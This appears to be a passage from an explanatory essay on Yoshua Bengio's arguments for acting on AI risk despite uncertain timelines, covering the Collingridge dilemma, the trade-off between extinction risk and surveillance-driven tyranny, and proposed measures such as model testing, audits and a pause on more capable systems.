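Bengio thinks governments can act without knowing when superhuman AI will arrive. In the FAQ he hopes the sceptics are right that it is many decades away, because people would then have more time to prepare. But since nobody can rule out a few years, he recommends "agnostic prudence". Governments prepare for pandemics without knowing when the next one will come. They are also slow. If a treaty takes ten years to negotiate and the danger becomes clear only three years before it arrives, a treaty begun at that point will be seven years late, whether the danger comes in 2035 or 2075.

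One objection is that nobody could have written sensible safety rules for aircraft before the Wright brothers flew. Bengio answers that ChatGPT, with over 100 million users, was already well past that stage, and that some rules don't depend on the details. For example, countries regulate dangerous biological agents without knowing which germ somebody might use. But he concedes that regulators of new technology face the Collingridge dilemma. Early on they don't know enough to write good rules, and by the time they do, the technology is so widespread that it is hard to change.

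The FAQ's imaginary sceptic raises a deeper objection, arguing that people should give little weight to remote and uncertain scenarios and that fear of extinction could itself lead to disaster, for example if governments used it to justify constant surveillance of everyone. Bengio replies that an uncertain event isn't necessarily an unlikely one, and that human extinction would be so bad that even a small chance of it deserves attention. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because permanent tyranny would be a catastrophe too. Bengio takes that danger seriously, and he rejects mass surveillance partly because he thinks authoritarian governments would handle AI worse.

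The dates matter again once the precautions carry a risk. Suppose a strict global regime would halve the risk from AI but had a 1% chance of producing a lasting dictatorship, and that both outcomes were equally bad. At the table's starting point, the regime would remove 0.45 percentage points of risk and add 1, so it would do more harm than good. With the shorter timeline, it would remove 3.15 points and be well worth having.

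Uncertain dates are therefore reason enough for modest measures, such as testing the most powerful models, auditing AI companies and requiring them to report what they are building. Bengio proposed measures like these in 2023, and they would also help against ordinary harms. By November 2026 he was asking for much more, telling CBS News that there was an urgent need to stop the advance towards more capable systems that people aren't sure how to control. Stopping would delay medical and scientific benefits, so it is much easier to justify if dangerous AI is a few years away than if it is fifty years away.
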